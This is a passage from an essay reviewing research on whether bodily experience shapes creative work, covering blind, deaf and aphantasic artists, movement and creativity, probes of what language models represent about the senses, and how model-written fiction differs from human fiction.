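These studies all tested what people know, but creative skill also requires making things. The Turkish painter Eşref Armağan, who has been blind since birth, paints landscapes and objects in colour. Hayhoe, Cohen and Garcia Carrizosa, in *Locke and Hume's Philosophical Theory of Color*, call him the only known successful artist born without any vision to do so.

People can feel outlines, which helps explain why blind people can draw them. Kennedy and Juricevic report that people blind from birth, with little or no experience of drawing, can make outline pictures after a few minutes' practice with a kit that produces raised lines. Perspective seems harder, because it depends on how things look from one place. A blind girl in Rome, who had drawn a great deal, drew near and far objects of the same size equally large. A blind woman in New York drew parallel lines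 converging with distance. Armağan's drawings come close to three-point perspective, in which lines converge in all three dimensions.

Kennedy and Juricevic argue that people can learn this through touch too, because the directions from a person's body to objects converge in the same way. Suppose someone stands midway between two parallel walls one metre apart and points to a spot on each wall, one metre ahead. The angle between their arms is 2 × arctan(0.5/1), or about 53 degrees. For spots three metres ahead, it is 2 × arctan(0.5/3), or about 19 degrees. A blind person who has walked around a room and reached for things in it therefore has the information needed for perspective, although sighted people may also have told Armağan that distant things look smaller.

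In *Neural and behavioral correlates of drawing in an early blind painter* (2008), Amedi, Merabet and colleagues scanned Armağan's brain while he drew objects he had explored by touch. Regions that sighted people use for vision were more active when he drew than when he scribbled. In people blind from birth, these regions also respond to language and other demanding tasks, so we can't tell from this activity what his experience was like, including whether he saw the objects in his mind.

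He can't have learned about colour through touch. Hayhoe and colleagues sent him a questionnaire through his manager, who translated his answers. They concluded that he learned about colour "symbolically" and uses it creatively. They rely on a hierarchy of learning in which creating comes after remembering and understanding, so anyone who creates with colour must already understand it. This assumes that creating requires understanding, which is the point in dispute. By the same standard, any program that produced an original picture would understand colour, and few people who doubt that machines understand anything would accept that.

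If Armağan has never seen, his case alone refutes the claim that a person must see in order to paint pictures that sighted people recognise and enjoy. It can't show how common this ability is, or which part of his history produced it. He has had decades of practice, and sighted people can tell him when a sky looks wrong. In the terms of imitation learning, he gets corrections on his own attempts as well as descriptions of other people's work.

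### Deaf musicians and artists without mental images

The Scottish percussionist Evelyn Glennie has been profoundly deaf since about the age of 12 and has had a long career as a soloist. She often performs barefoot to feel the vibrations through the floor. In her *Hearing Essay*, she describes putting her hands on a classroom wall while her teacher played notes on the timpani. She learned to tell pitches apart by where in her body she felt them, with low notes mainly in her legs and feet and high ones in her face, neck and chest.

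Glennie's case is a weaker test than Armağan's because she could hear as a child. She had perfect pitch before she lost her hearing, and she matched what she felt to the notes she remembered. Her case shows that a musician can keep and develop a skill through another sense once hearing has helped to build it. The same goes for Beethoven, who had composed for years before he became deaf.

Some visual artists have aphantasia, which means they can't deliberately form mental images. One is Glen Keane, the animator who designed Ariel for Disney's *The Little Mermaid*. Pixar co-founder Ed Catmull also has aphantasia. When he surveyed 540 of his colleagues, the production managers reported slightly stronger imagery than the artists.

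Self-reports about mental images are difficult to check, but drawings can help. Bainbridge and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Aphantasia through Drawing*, showed photographs of rooms to 61 people with aphantasia and 52 people with ordinary imagery, then asked them to draw the rooms from memory. Those with aphantasia drew fewer objects and used less colour, but they placed objects as accurately as the others did and added fewer objects that were not in the photographs. When they could look at the photographs while drawing, they did as well as the others.

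An artist who can't picture a mermaid can therefore still draw one, look at the page and change what is wrong. Gehry worked in much the same way when he judged a cardboard model by eye. Keane can work without an inner picture, but his skill still depends on looking at real drawings and real people.

### Thinking on foot

Other researchers have changed how people move and measured the effect on their ideas. *Give Your Ideas Some Legs* (Oppezzo and Schwartz, 2014) reports four experiments with 176 people. In the first, students thought of unusual uses for everyday objects, first while sitting and then walking on a treadmill, and 81% did better when walking. Only 23% did better when walking on puzzles with one right answer, such as finding a word that goes with "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake" ("cheese"). In another experiment, people who sat down after a walk kept some of the benefit.

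The last experiment separated the effects of walking and being outdoors, and showed that both helped. Participants invented analogies while sitting indoors, walking on a treadmill, walking outside, or being pushed along the same outdoor route in a wheelchair. Everyone who walked outside invented at least one original, high-quality analogy, compared with half of those who sat indoors.

Later work broadly supports the effect but suggests that it is less specific to walking. Rominger and colleagues (2022) pooled studies of exercise in *Acute and Chronic Physical Activity Increases Creative Ideation Performance* and found that both single sessions and regular exercise helped people come up with creative ideas. In *Motor Restrictions Impair Divergent Thinking during Walking and during Sitting* (2022), Murali and Händel found that people had more ideas when they could move freely than when they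 had to restrict their movements, whether they were walking or sitting.

Improved mood may not explain why exercise helps creative thinking. Steinberg and colleagues (1997), in *Exercise Enhances Creativity Independently of Mood*, tested 63 people after aerobic exercise and after a dull video. Exercise improved both mood and creative thinking, but the people whose mood improved most were not reliably the ones whose creative thinking improved most. This leaves other general explanations, such as greater alertness or looser attention.

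None of this shows that bodily knowledge shapes the ideas themselves. Walking helps people think of uses for a button, although walking has little to do with buttons. If walking works by loosening attention, a machine could get a similar benefit without walking, and raising a language model's temperature already makes its answers less predictable. Evidence for bodily knowledge would have to show a more specific effect, such as hand movements affecting ideas about things people handle more than ideas about clouds.

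In *Gesture Facilitates Children's Creative Thinking* (Kirk and Lewis, 2017), children thought of new uses for everyday objects, and most of their gestures acted out something one could do with the object. Children who gestured more had more ideas, and encouraging children to gesture increased the number of ideas they had. But stopping them from gesturing did not significantly reduce that number, so the movements helped but were not necessary. Gestures also reflect people's own experience. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences in Blind and Sighted Individuals*, blind people gestured less often than sighted people for animals and for objects too big to handle, but just as often for things they could pick up.

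The most specific results come from simpler tasks. Ostarek and Bottini review experiments in which squeezing a ball slowed people down when they named tools whose handles pointed towards the busy hand. In a study of 198 people who judged whether words named living or non-living things, a hand task interfered more with words for things they had more experience of handling. In a study of 205 people, a visual task interfered more with the same judgment for things they knew mainly by sight. Mood or alertness can't easily explain these effects, because either should affect all words alike. The results suggest that people use some of the same brain systems to handle a hammer and to think about one.

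They don't show that people must do so, because the participants still understood the words, only more slowly or less accurately. In most studies, people born without hands recognise and remember other people's hand actions about as well as anyone else, though one study found that they had more trouble remembering hand postures for a short time. Nobody appears to have tested whether keeping a writer's hand busy worsens their description of kneading, which would test more directly whether bodily knowledge enters the writing.

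### One sense at a time

Studies of people who manage without one sense leave open how much their other senses contribute. People born without hands can watch other people's hands. Ostarek and Bottini point out that a blind person can understand "glimmer" partly through sounds that come and go, or "stare" through the effort of holding attention on something.

Information theory shows why the results can't simply be added up. Let W be some fact about the world, and let S, T and L be what sight, touch and other people's words reveal about it. What a blind person misses is I(W; S | T, L), the information that sight adds for someone who already has touch and language. A learner that has only words misses more:

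I(W; S, T | L) = I(W; T | L) + I(W; S | T, L)

Suppose a loaf is equally likely to be round or square, and nobody mentions which. A blind person can feel its shape, so sight would add nothing and the last term is 0. A person without touch can see the shape, so touch would add nothing. Researchers studying either person would find the missing sense dispensable. But someone with neither sense lacks the whole bit of information about the shape and can only guess.

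Helen Keller came unusually close to this position. She lost her sight and hearing at 19 months and became a successful author whose prose was full of colours and sounds. At 11, she wrote a story called "The Frost King" that closely resembled a published story by Margaret Canby. Someone had apparently spelled Canby's story into her hand years before, but Keller had no memory of it. She later wrote that she could not always tell her own thoughts from those she had read. Critics make a similar complaint about language models, though Keller went on to write books that were distinctly her own.

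Even so, Keller could feel, smell, taste and move. She got hungry, had friends and quarrelled with people, and she learned her first words from a teacher who spelled "water" into one hand while water ran over the other. She also started with a human brain, an advantage that Collins came to think essential in Madeleine's case. Her life is good evidence that a writer can manage without sight and hearing, the senses that supply most literary description. But she could connect the word "water" with something cold and wet, and a model trained only on text has no such experience to start from.

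Comparing models with blind people can also lead us to underestimate the models. The blind participants had heard and read only what one person can in a lifetime, and half of them did not say that bananas are yellow. A language model is trained on far more text, so it may have learned facts about appearance that many blind people have never had reason to learn.

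## Tests of what models represent about how things look, feel and move

Researchers can ask a language model the questions that psychologists ask blind and sighted people about appearance. They can also read the numbers inside the model while it answers, and change them to see the effect. Such studies have found that models contain a good deal of information about how things look and feel, and less about how bodies move. They have also found a large difference between what models can produce when asked and what they include in their output unprompted. This matters for creative work because a novelist has to think of the stickiness of dough without being asked.

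### Rating flowers and justice

Psychologists have published large tables of word ratings, called norms. For the Lancaster norms, 3,500 people rated from 0 to 5 how strongly they experience what each word refers to through six senses and through actions with five parts of the body. The six senses are the familiar five plus interoception, the sensing of the body's inner states. For the Glasgow norms, 829 people rated words on more general qualities, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to picture they are.

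*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini, all now several generations old. The models received nearly the same instructions as the human raters. At first the models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers asked how strongly human beings experience each thing.

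The researchers compared each model with individual people, using the agreement between two people as the standard. Testing four models on 18 qualities gave 72 comparisons. The table shows how many of these revealed no credible shortfall in the model.

| Qualities | GPT-4 | The other three models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General (pleasantness, size and so on) | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 | 16 of 28 |
| Senses | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 | 4 of 24 |
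| Movement | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 | 2 of 20 |

Every success with the senses and movement came from GPT-4. On sight, touch, and actions of the hand and arm, its answers matched those of individual people more closely than people's answers matched each other.

Matching the correlation between two people is a lower standard than it sounds, because individual ratings are noisy. Suppose each person's ratings combine a shared view with random variation. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.36, the average of a very large group correlates with each person's at √0.36, or 0.6. A model that correlated with individuals at 0.4 would pass the test but fall well short of the group's 0.6. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a model matches people. The older models failed even this standard on movement, which is fairly strong evidence that they did not match people there.

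Xu and colleagues also used representational similarity analysis. This method measures the distance between every two words based on their ratings, so that pasta is closer to noodles than to roses, and checks whether a model's distances rank the pairs in the same order as people's. By this measure, the two GPT models matched people almost as closely on the senses as on general qualities, but much less closely on movement.

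The researchers offer two explanations for the models' poor results on movement. People may seldom describe their movements, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. The ratings are consistent with both. Waiters rarely write down what their back muscles do when they lift a loaded tray, so a model trained on text would do badly on this movement even if it could have learned about it from a detailed enough description.

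### Whether pictures made the difference

GPT-4 and Gemini learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned from text alone. To see whether the images had helped, Xu and colleagues measured how closely people's ratings of words for each quality correlate with their ratings for sight. The correlation with sight is 0.69 for how easy a word is to picture, but only 0.01 for taste. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly in the qualities closest to sight, and the link with sight accounted for about 70% of the variation in the size of the improvement (R² = 0.70). For Gemini and PaLM, the figure was 26% (R² = 0.26).

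GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in more than its training on images, though, and OpenAI has not published the details of how GPT-4 was trained. GPT-3.5 already matched people on pleasantness and excitement, which have little to do with sight, so GPT-4 had less room to improve there. Some of the largest gains don't fit the explanation that images made the difference. On taste, GPT-3.5 fell short of the agreement between people by 2.79 standard deviations and GPT-4 by only 0.05, and pictures of food are unlikely to explain such a large improvement.

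Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, which learned from text, performed about as well as GPT-4. This further weakens the case that visual training helps, but they acknowledge that they could not isolate its effect. Doing so would require two models that differ only in the images they were trained on.

### Newer models, and what a rating leaves out

More recent models do much better on the senses. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) repeated, with 21 models, an experiment in which people rated how strongly they related 751 nouns to 14 things, including colour, touch, emotion and time. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave ratings whose correlation with people's averaged 0.76 over the 14, while a correlation of about 0.87 would be expected between two groups of people.

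On the sensory items alone, several leading models scored between 0.84 and 0.89. Size made a great difference among the Gemma 3 models, with the smallest scoring −0.09 and the largest 0.70. But Qwen3 8B, a fairly small model trained only on text, reached 0.81, so the poor results of 2023 did not reflect a fixed limit on what models can learn about the senses from text.

Models were still weakest on movement. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.12 on the one item about it, while a much smaller Gemma model scored 0.69. Gemini is very unlikely to have less information than Gemma about what moves, so some of these low scores may come from how a model interprets the question.

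Accurate ratings are also limited evidence that a model has the knowledge a writer needs. The ratings measure how much a sense is involved, but most good description depends on what that sense detects. Dough and sandpaper would both get high ratings for touch, although they feel very different. The Lancaster norms have also been public for years, so a newer model's training data may include some of the answers.

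### Reading the senses out of word statistics

Researchers can avoid the problem of published answers by using older, simpler systems. Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, collected ratings from 378 Mandarin speakers and tried to predict them from word vectors based on Chinese web pages and news. For each sense or body part, they fitted a simple formula to nine tenths of the words and used it to predict the ratings for the rest, repeating this until every word had a prediction.

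A simple predictor of this kind is called a probe. Its predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.62 on average, ranging from 0.39 for taste to 0.78 for sight. The new ratings also correlated at 0.62 with those of an earlier group of Chinese speakers, although that comparison covered only nouns. Word statistics therefore predicted people's ratings about as well as other people's ratings did. The probe still made noticeable errors, such as predicting a taste rating of 3.0 out of 5 for breakfast, which people rated 4.5.

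In *Words that make SENSE*, Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026) trained a small network called SENSE to predict the Lancaster ratings from word vectors, using 34,110 English words and phrases. With the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, guessing the average for every word gave a mean squared error of 0.028. SENSE reduced this to 0.016 with vectors from BERT, an early language model. On the original scale of 0 to 5, this is a real but modest improvement, with the typical error falling from about 0.84 points (5 × √0.028) to about 0.63 (5 × √0.016).

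Gupta and colleagues found their smallest errors for taste and smell, while Chen and colleagues found their weakest correlations there. Both results probably arise because most things have almost no taste or smell. Over 80% of the Chinese words scored below 1 on each. A predictor that rates nearly every word close to zero makes small errors, but it can't rank words like "promise" and "theory" by smell, which people can't do with any confidence either.

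Gupta and colleagues also used SENSE to pick out invented words such as "crilollering", which it rated as strongly connected with hearing. Then 281 students chose the three words in each set of seven that best fitted a given sense or part of the body. Their choices correlated with SENSE's predictions for 6 of the 11 categories, most strongly for inner sensations (0.73) and hearing (0.69), but not reliably for touch or smell. The sound or spelling of a word can carry such associations, as "gl" does in glitter, gleam and glow, and people who invent names for characters or monsters rely on them.

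### Colour without eyes

Colour allows a more exact test, because researchers can measure how alike two colours look. The CIELAB system maps colours as points, spaced roughly according to how different they look to people. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared these distances with the distances between colour terms in text-only models and found a partial match. Simple counts of neighbouring words matched to some extent, and language models matched more closely.

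Abdou and colleagues found a better match for warm colours than for cool ones. The match was worse for terms that tend to occur in fixed phrases, which makes sense because phrases like "red tape" and "a white lie" contain no information about how red or white looks. Other researchers have since reported related findings for more language models, according to *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026).

*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) tracks the match through a model's layers, the successive steps that process text. The match typically rose in the middle layers and collapsed in the later ones, which are closer to the choice of the next word. Its peak was three to four times higher for descriptions with a basic colour term, such as "bright red", than for those without one, such as "dull teal", which a novelist describing the sea is more likely to want.

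The match concerns relations between colours, such as red looking more like orange than like blue. People blind from birth can also learn these relations, so a model that has learned them need not have anything like the experience of red.

Probes can also find information that the model never uses. Someone can calculate the time of day from a shadow on a wall, but the wall does nothing with that information. To find out whether a model uses information, researchers have to change it inside the model and see whether the output changes. Nanda and colleagues did this by flipping a piece on Othello-GPT's internal board.

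### Teaching a model to use the scale

Ratings that match people's poorly don't prove that a model lacks the information, either. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, started with GPT-4o-mini, whose ratings for sight had a correlation of −0.08 with people's. It is very unlikely that the model lacked the information that people can see a banana but not an opinion.

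After further training on people's ratings of 2,358 English words, the model's match with people on 1,572 other words rose from 0.19 to 0.72 in the similarity analysis. For the word "shouter", the original model gave fairly even ratings, while the retrained model gave high ones for hearing and the mouth, as people do.

Ratings of other words don't contain the fact that shouting involves the mouth, so the model probably had that fact already and learned how to express it on the scale. This is a more modest reading than that of Wu and colleagues, who describe the result as narrowing an "embodiment gap". The transfer between languages fits the more modest reading. Training on Dutch ratings, which covered only the senses, raised the match for English words to 0.58 and also improved the match for movement, from 0.11 to 0.35.

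Training on multiple-choice questions about the senses helped much less. On 5 of the 11 senses and body parts, the resulting model rated words no better than the original. If training had given the model a more bodily understanding of things in general, we would expect it to improve ratings as well as answers to questions. The improvement seems to depend on the form of the task.

### Telling a model to see

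A few words in a prompt can also bring out sensory information. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave captions to Qwen3 models trained only on text. They asked the model to imagine seeing or hearing what a caption described, or gave no such cue, and let it continue for 128 tokens. They averaged the model's internal states over the continuation and compared them with those of a vision model that was trained only on images and was given the pictures.

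The comparison uses nearest neighbours. For each of 1,024 Wikipedia captions, the researchers found the captions that the language model treated as most similar. They did the same for the pictures with the vision model, and counted the overlap:

alignment = the average, over all items, of (number of shared neighbours) / k

Here k is the number of neighbours considered. If k is 10 and the two models share three neighbours for a picture of fried rice, that picture scores 0.3. By chance, the models would share about one in a hundred neighbours.

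The cue to see brought the language model's states closer to those of the vision model and further from those of a model trained on sounds. The cue to hear had the opposite effect. One caption described nasi goreng Pattaya, fried rice in a pouch of omelette. Without a cue, the model wrote about where people eat the dish, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a lizard from Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea. After the cue to see, the model wrote about omelette, shrimp and vegetables, and the caption's nearest neighbours were other dishes.

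To test whether the wording mattered, Wang and colleagues had the model's continuations rewritten to remove sensory words but keep the same events. The match with both the vision model and the sound model dropped. Adding ten random visual words to each caption also made the match worse, so the details had to suit the scene. The cue sometimes backfired, as when the model was asked to picture a map of Suess, a crater on Mars, but went off topic and wrote about Narnia and Dr. Seuss.

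"Perceive" is a strong word for this, because the cue had that effect on the model's states only when the model went on to write, not when it just read the caption. The model seems to have written about ingredients instead of geography, and its internal states changed accordingly. But the details were mostly right, even though the model had never been given a picture. In a further test, a Qwen3 model answered questions about images from captions alone, and telling it to imagine seeing the scene raised its score from 64.78% to 67.14%. The model had useful information about appearance that it did not fully use without that instruction.

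### When nobody names the rule

An older study, Lee and Lim's *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language* (2024), gives a more extreme example of the same problem. It introduced the H-Test, ten tasks about how language looks and sounds. In each task, a model saw 50 examples sorted into two groups and had to place new ones. In one task, every sentence in the first group ended in "ly"; in another, the words in the first group rhymed. Guessing would score 50%. Of six leading text-only models, five averaged between 45% and 52%, and the sixth averaged 60%. Neither larger models from the same families nor models shown more examples did much better.

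Lee and Lim compare the models to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. She knows every fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. They argue that the models lack something they could learn only by sensing language.

Most of the tasks don't need senses, though. A very short program can check whether a sentence ends in "ly", and so can a blind person reading Braille. But a model's tokens often cover a whole word, which hides its spelling. Rhyme does depend on sound, but a pronouncing dictionary records it in print. The results also changed quickly. GPT-4 at first scored over 80%, but the researchers could not repeat this a few weeks later. GPT-4o then did about as well as GPT-4 had at first, and they could not explain the improvement.

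The design of the H-Test is more informative than its scores. The researchers deliberately withheld the rule from the models. If they had asked whether a sentence started with a vowel, a model could have worked out the answer from the memorised facts that "elephant" starts with "e" and "e" is a vowel. The models probably had much of the information they needed but did not identify it as relevant.

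### What comes to mind first

The property-listing experiments by Chlapanis and colleagues tested what models freely associate with abstract ideas. In the main experiment, 21 models each listed four things for each of 293 abstract nouns. The instructions gave "hug, friends, joy, sun" as example answers for "sympathy". A hug is something one can sense or do, friends are social, joy is an inner state, and the sun is only an association. The researchers sorted all the answers into these four categories and compared them with people's answers from an earlier study.

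People's answers were about inner states and emotions 32.5% of the time, and were verbal associations 26% of the time. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 13.5% and 44.7%, and other leading models were similar. Models mentioned things one can sense or do about as often as people did, so their main shortfall was in emotions and inner states.

Even there, models and people mentioned them for different words. Suppose people think of a racing heart for "panic" and of nothing bodily for "theory", while a model does the reverse. They would give the same number of bodily answers but disagree about both words. To measure agreement, the researchers correlated how often people and models used each category for each word, then averaged the four correlations. The best model reached 0.38, while two groups of people would reach about 0.97. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and the models were much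 more like each other than like people.

The people in this experiment were German speakers, while the models worked with English translations, which could have lowered the match. But a second experiment used an English study and gave nearly the same result, with 0.37 for the best model and 0.92 for people. It also included concrete words, on which models did better, reaching up to 0.53, though Chlapanis and colleagues put little weight on how far this still is from the human figure.

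Even when the comparison is limited to 93 nouns that appeared in both tasks, the models reached 78% of the human level when they rated words but only 32% when they listed properties. The models left emotion out of their lists, although their ratings identified which words people connect with it.

Several simple explanations don't account for the gap. Asking the models for twelve properties instead of four didn't close it. Telling them to recall moments when they had experienced something made the answers of all three leading models less like people's, perhaps because the models had no such moments to recall. Telling them to write the first things an ordinary person would think of helped two of the three a little.

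Post-training is responsible for part of the shortfall in answers about inner states that Kadambi and colleagues' emphasis on internal embodiment would lead one to expect. Chlapanis and colleagues compared two models before and after this stage. Qwen3 8B's correlation with people fell from 0.45 to 0.36, and the share of its answers about inner states fell from 22.5% to 17.6%. Gemma 3 4B changed in the same direction. The lack of a body can't explain these changes, but it could explain the rest of the difference, since both models were far from people even before post-training. The comparison is rough because the untuned models needed extra examples to follow the task, and those examples affected their answers.

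### Turning up a feature

Chlapanis and colleagues also looked for the missing information inside two Gemma 3 models. They used sparse autoencoders, programs that describe a model's internal state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as food or anger.

To find candidate features, the researchers took nouns that people strongly connect with the senses, inner states or other people, and wrote sentences that stopped just before each noun. They recorded which features were active at that point, then checked how well each candidate's activity tracked people's ratings of 751 other nouns. For most kinds of rating, the best feature's activity correlated with people's ratings at between 0.6 and 0.8, in some cases better than the model's own ratings did.

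Picking the best of many features inflates the correlation, but chance can't explain correlations this high. With 751 words, correlations for unrelated features have a standard deviation of about 1/√750, or 0.04, so even the highest of several thousand should stay below 0.2. What the features represent is less clear. One of the best features for the senses responded mainly to food, and one of the best for movement responded mainly to forceful or momentous events. A feature that responds to food will correlate quite well with taste ratings even if it contains nothing about how food tastes.

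The researchers then held a feature at a high value while the smaller Gemma model listed properties. Turning up the feature for inner states raised the share of answers about inner states by 9.4 percentage points. The sensory feature raised the share of sensory and movement answers by 5.3 points, and the social feature raised that of social answers by 14.7. This is better evidence than a correlation, because changing the feature changed what the model wrote. But it shows only that the feature can affect the output when someone sets it artificially high. Chlapanis and colleagues treat the experiment as a check on their method and don't think it closes the gap between the model and people.

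The first four words that come to mind are only a starting point for a writer. Someone writing about grief may first think of black clothes and rain, reject both, and then remember being unable to swallow. A model can also reread a draft and check what a character's body is doing. The ratings suggest that it could often describe this sensibly, though it may not check without being prompted, as the property lists suggest. The user can prompt it to, but then that part of the skill belongs to the user.

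## How fiction written by models differs from fiction written by people

A request for a story about a bakery doesn't specify whether anyone smells the bread, so the story shows what a model includes without being told to. Because models have no bodies, the obvious prediction is that they will leave out bodily experience.

### Counting sensory words

Hicke, Hamilton and Mimno (2025) tested this prediction in *The Zero Body Problem*. They took 1,000 story prompts from a Reddit forum, each with a story that a person had posted by 2018, and collected a story for every prompt from each of 19 models. They scored all 20,000 stories on twelve scales. Eleven cover the senses and body parts in the Lancaster norms, and the twelfth is concreteness, the degree to which a word refers to something people can perceive.

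To get a story's score for touch, they multiplied each word's touch rating by a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is higher for words that occur in fewer stories, so "sourdough" counts for more than "said". Then they averaged the results:

score = Σ (rating × weight) / number of rated words

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a story consists of "then" (rating 0, weight 0.1), "press" (rating 4, weight 0.4) and "dough" (rating 3, weight 0.8). Its touch score is (0 + 1.6 + 2.4) / 3, or about 1.33. The human stories averaged 0.30 for touch, because real stories are full of words like "then". The method ignores context, so the word "grasps" raises the score for hands even in "she grasps the idea".

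Every model differed significantly from people on at least ten of the twelve scales. Gemini models used more sensory language than people on most scales, while most Llama, OLMo, Phi and Qwen models used less. For a prompt about a person who works out that God meets everyone in disguise, Gemini 2.0 Flash began with a chipped mug warming the narrator's hands, while Phi 4 began with a narrator explaining a knack for noticing odd things.

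The average differences were small compared with the scores. With 1,000 pairs of stories, a difference is statistically significant once it exceeds about 0.06 (1.96/√1000) of the standard deviation of the differences between pairs. The result is therefore strong evidence that models and people differ, though it only weakly suggests that a reader would notice.

Neither Gemini nor Phi has a body, so the lack of one can't explain why they differ from people in opposite directions. The models also seemed able to recognise sensory language. Hicke and colleagues trained probes on the internal states of five small or older models, and for most of the senses the probes accounted for 30% to 60% of the variation in stories' scores. The exception was the torso, where no probe exceeded 17%.

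Hicke and colleagues suspected that post-training caused these differences, and examined 44,848 pairs of chatbot replies in which raters had preferred one reply to the other. The rejected replies scored higher on most scales of sensory language, especially sight, but the preferred replies scored higher on inner sensations. The Llama, Phi and Qwen models tended to fall furthest below people on the scales where rejected replies scored higher, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.92.

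This is suggestive, but each correlation is based on only twelve points, and the replies came from ordinary chatbot conversations. Of these companies, only Microsoft is known to have used this dataset, for Phi 4. The correlation was negative for the Gemini models, although they had also gone through post-training. Different preference data might explain that, but nobody outside Google can check.

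### Atmosphere in an eating house

In *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds*, Rohrbacher, Nieth and colleagues (2026) studied sentences in context. They gave four models the opening sentences of 1,000 English and 1,000 German works of fiction. Each model continued every opening for four chapters, producing 8,000 stories in total. A classifier then sorted each sentence into one of five categories by how it presented space. In "action space", a character moves around or uses things. "Perceived space" is atmosphere, such as weather, smells and gloom. The other categories were a view from a fixed spot, neutral description, and no depiction of space.

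One opening came from Frank Norris's *McTeague* (1899), in which McTeague eats his Sunday dinner at a coffee-joint. Norris lists the heavy food, then sends McTeague to a saloon for a pitcher of beer and on to his office. There he takes off his shoes, fills the stove with coke and lies back, "crop-full, stupid, and warm". GPT-4.1's version keeps him at the table, turning a battered fork over in his hands, and describes a "sullen" sky and the smells of the room. Both versions describe many sensations, but most of Norris's result from what McTeague has eaten, drunk or lit, while GPT-4.1's come from the surroundings and would be much the same if he left.

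Atmosphere took up about 47% of the first 15 sentences in GPT-4.1's English fiction, compared with about 19% in the human fiction. The other models also exceeded the human figure. The table shows their shares over whole stories, as a range across the four quarters of a chapter.

| | Atmosphere, English | Atmosphere, German | Action, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.08 | 0.08 | |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24–0.33 | 0.18–0.28 | close to people or above |
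| Llama 3.3 | 0.25–0.29 | 0.08–0.11 | falls below people after the opening |
| Mistral 3.2 | 0.20–0.26 | 0.09–0.14 | mostly below people |
| Gemma 3 | 0.17–0.20 | 0.07–0.11 | below people throughout |

Rohrbacher and colleagues summarise models' stories as more atmospheric and less driven by action than people's. All four models wrote more atmospheric stories than people did in English, but GPT-4.1's stories were not less driven by action. In the first 15 sentences, only Gemma 3's stories clearly had less action than people's. GPT-4.1 also wrote fewer sentences that involve no physical space than people did, a category that includes much dialogue and reflection. Its extra atmosphere therefore seems to have replaced dialogue and reflection more than action.

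Three of the models wrote two to three times as much atmosphere as people did in English, but roughly the human amount in German. This difference is hard to explain by the models' lack of bodies, since they lacked bodies in both languages.

The classifier is fairly reliable. It agreed with human labels on 78% of sentences from the models' stories, about as often as two people agreed with each other, and it hardly ever confused action with atmosphere. The choice of human fiction is a bigger problem, because the English works date from 1800 to 1920, while the models received only a first sentence and a genre, with no instruction to write in an old style. Rohrbacher and colleagues found no trend in the use of space across those decades, but that is weak evidence about novels written a century later.

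Sentence length also affects the comparison. The human sentences in English averaged 25 words, and the models' averaged between 11 and 17. Each sentence gets one label, so Norris's long sentence about the coat, the stove and the warm, stupid feeling counts once, as action. A modern writer might split it into five sentences, one of them about the warmth, which would raise the share of atmosphere without changing the scene. A comparison with recent fiction would show how much of the gap comes from such changes in prose.

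### Tight chests and tidy plots

Much of the human fiction in *StoryScope* (2026), by Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, is more recent. The researchers took 10,272 short stories from a large collection of books, had a model infer a writing prompt from each, and gave the prompts to five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The human and model stories together numbered 61,608 and averaged about 5,000 words. Another model then answered 304 questions about each story, such as whether it jumps back in time. On a small sample, its answers matched those of two human annotators well.

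Russell and colleagues trained a classifier on the 257 questions that weren't about style. It distinguished human stories from models' stories with a macro-F1 of 93.2%. For each kind of story, F1 combines the share of the classifier's labels that are correct with the share of those stories that it finds. Macro-F1 averages the two scores. It suits this test because five out of six stories came from models, so a program that always answered "model" would be right 83% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 45%.

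Removing clichés and purple passages from 278 of Gemini's stories reduced the score on them only from 95.5% to 93.9%. The differences therefore go deeper than wording:

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion mostly shown through bodily sensations | 38% | 81% |
| Emotion mostly named outright | 29% | 8% |
| Smell among the main senses used | 57% | 82% |
| Narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
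| No subplots | 57% | 79% |
| Names particular books or authors | 47% | 24% |
| Main character's choices morally mixed | 59% | 38% |

The models described characters' physical sensations more than people did. Russell and colleagues say that a model gives a character a tight chest and a cold sweat where a person might write that the character was afraid. They also found that models more often used the setting to mirror a character's state of mind. This fits the extra atmosphere that Rohrbacher and colleagues measured, and makes it less likely that that result came only from the age of the novels they studied.

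These results refute the prediction that a writer without a body will leave out bodily detail. Someone who thinks bodily experience matters could reply that a writer who knew fear only from books would overuse its best-known symptoms. That is plausible, but a theory that can explain both too little bodily detail and too much needs a more specific prediction. One would be that models use the same few sensations for different feelings, such as a tight chest for fear, grief and embarrassment. Another would be that models get the details wrong more often than people do. None of these studies checked whether the sensations suited the situations.

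A more ordinary explanation is also possible, since writing teachers have long told students to show emotion instead of naming it. A model could have learned to do this from the many books and websites that repeat the advice, or from raters who like prose that follows it. Models can produce details that show emotion in a story, even though they seldom mentioned inner states when Chlapanis and colleagues asked them to list properties of abstract nouns.

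### How much rarer human stories are

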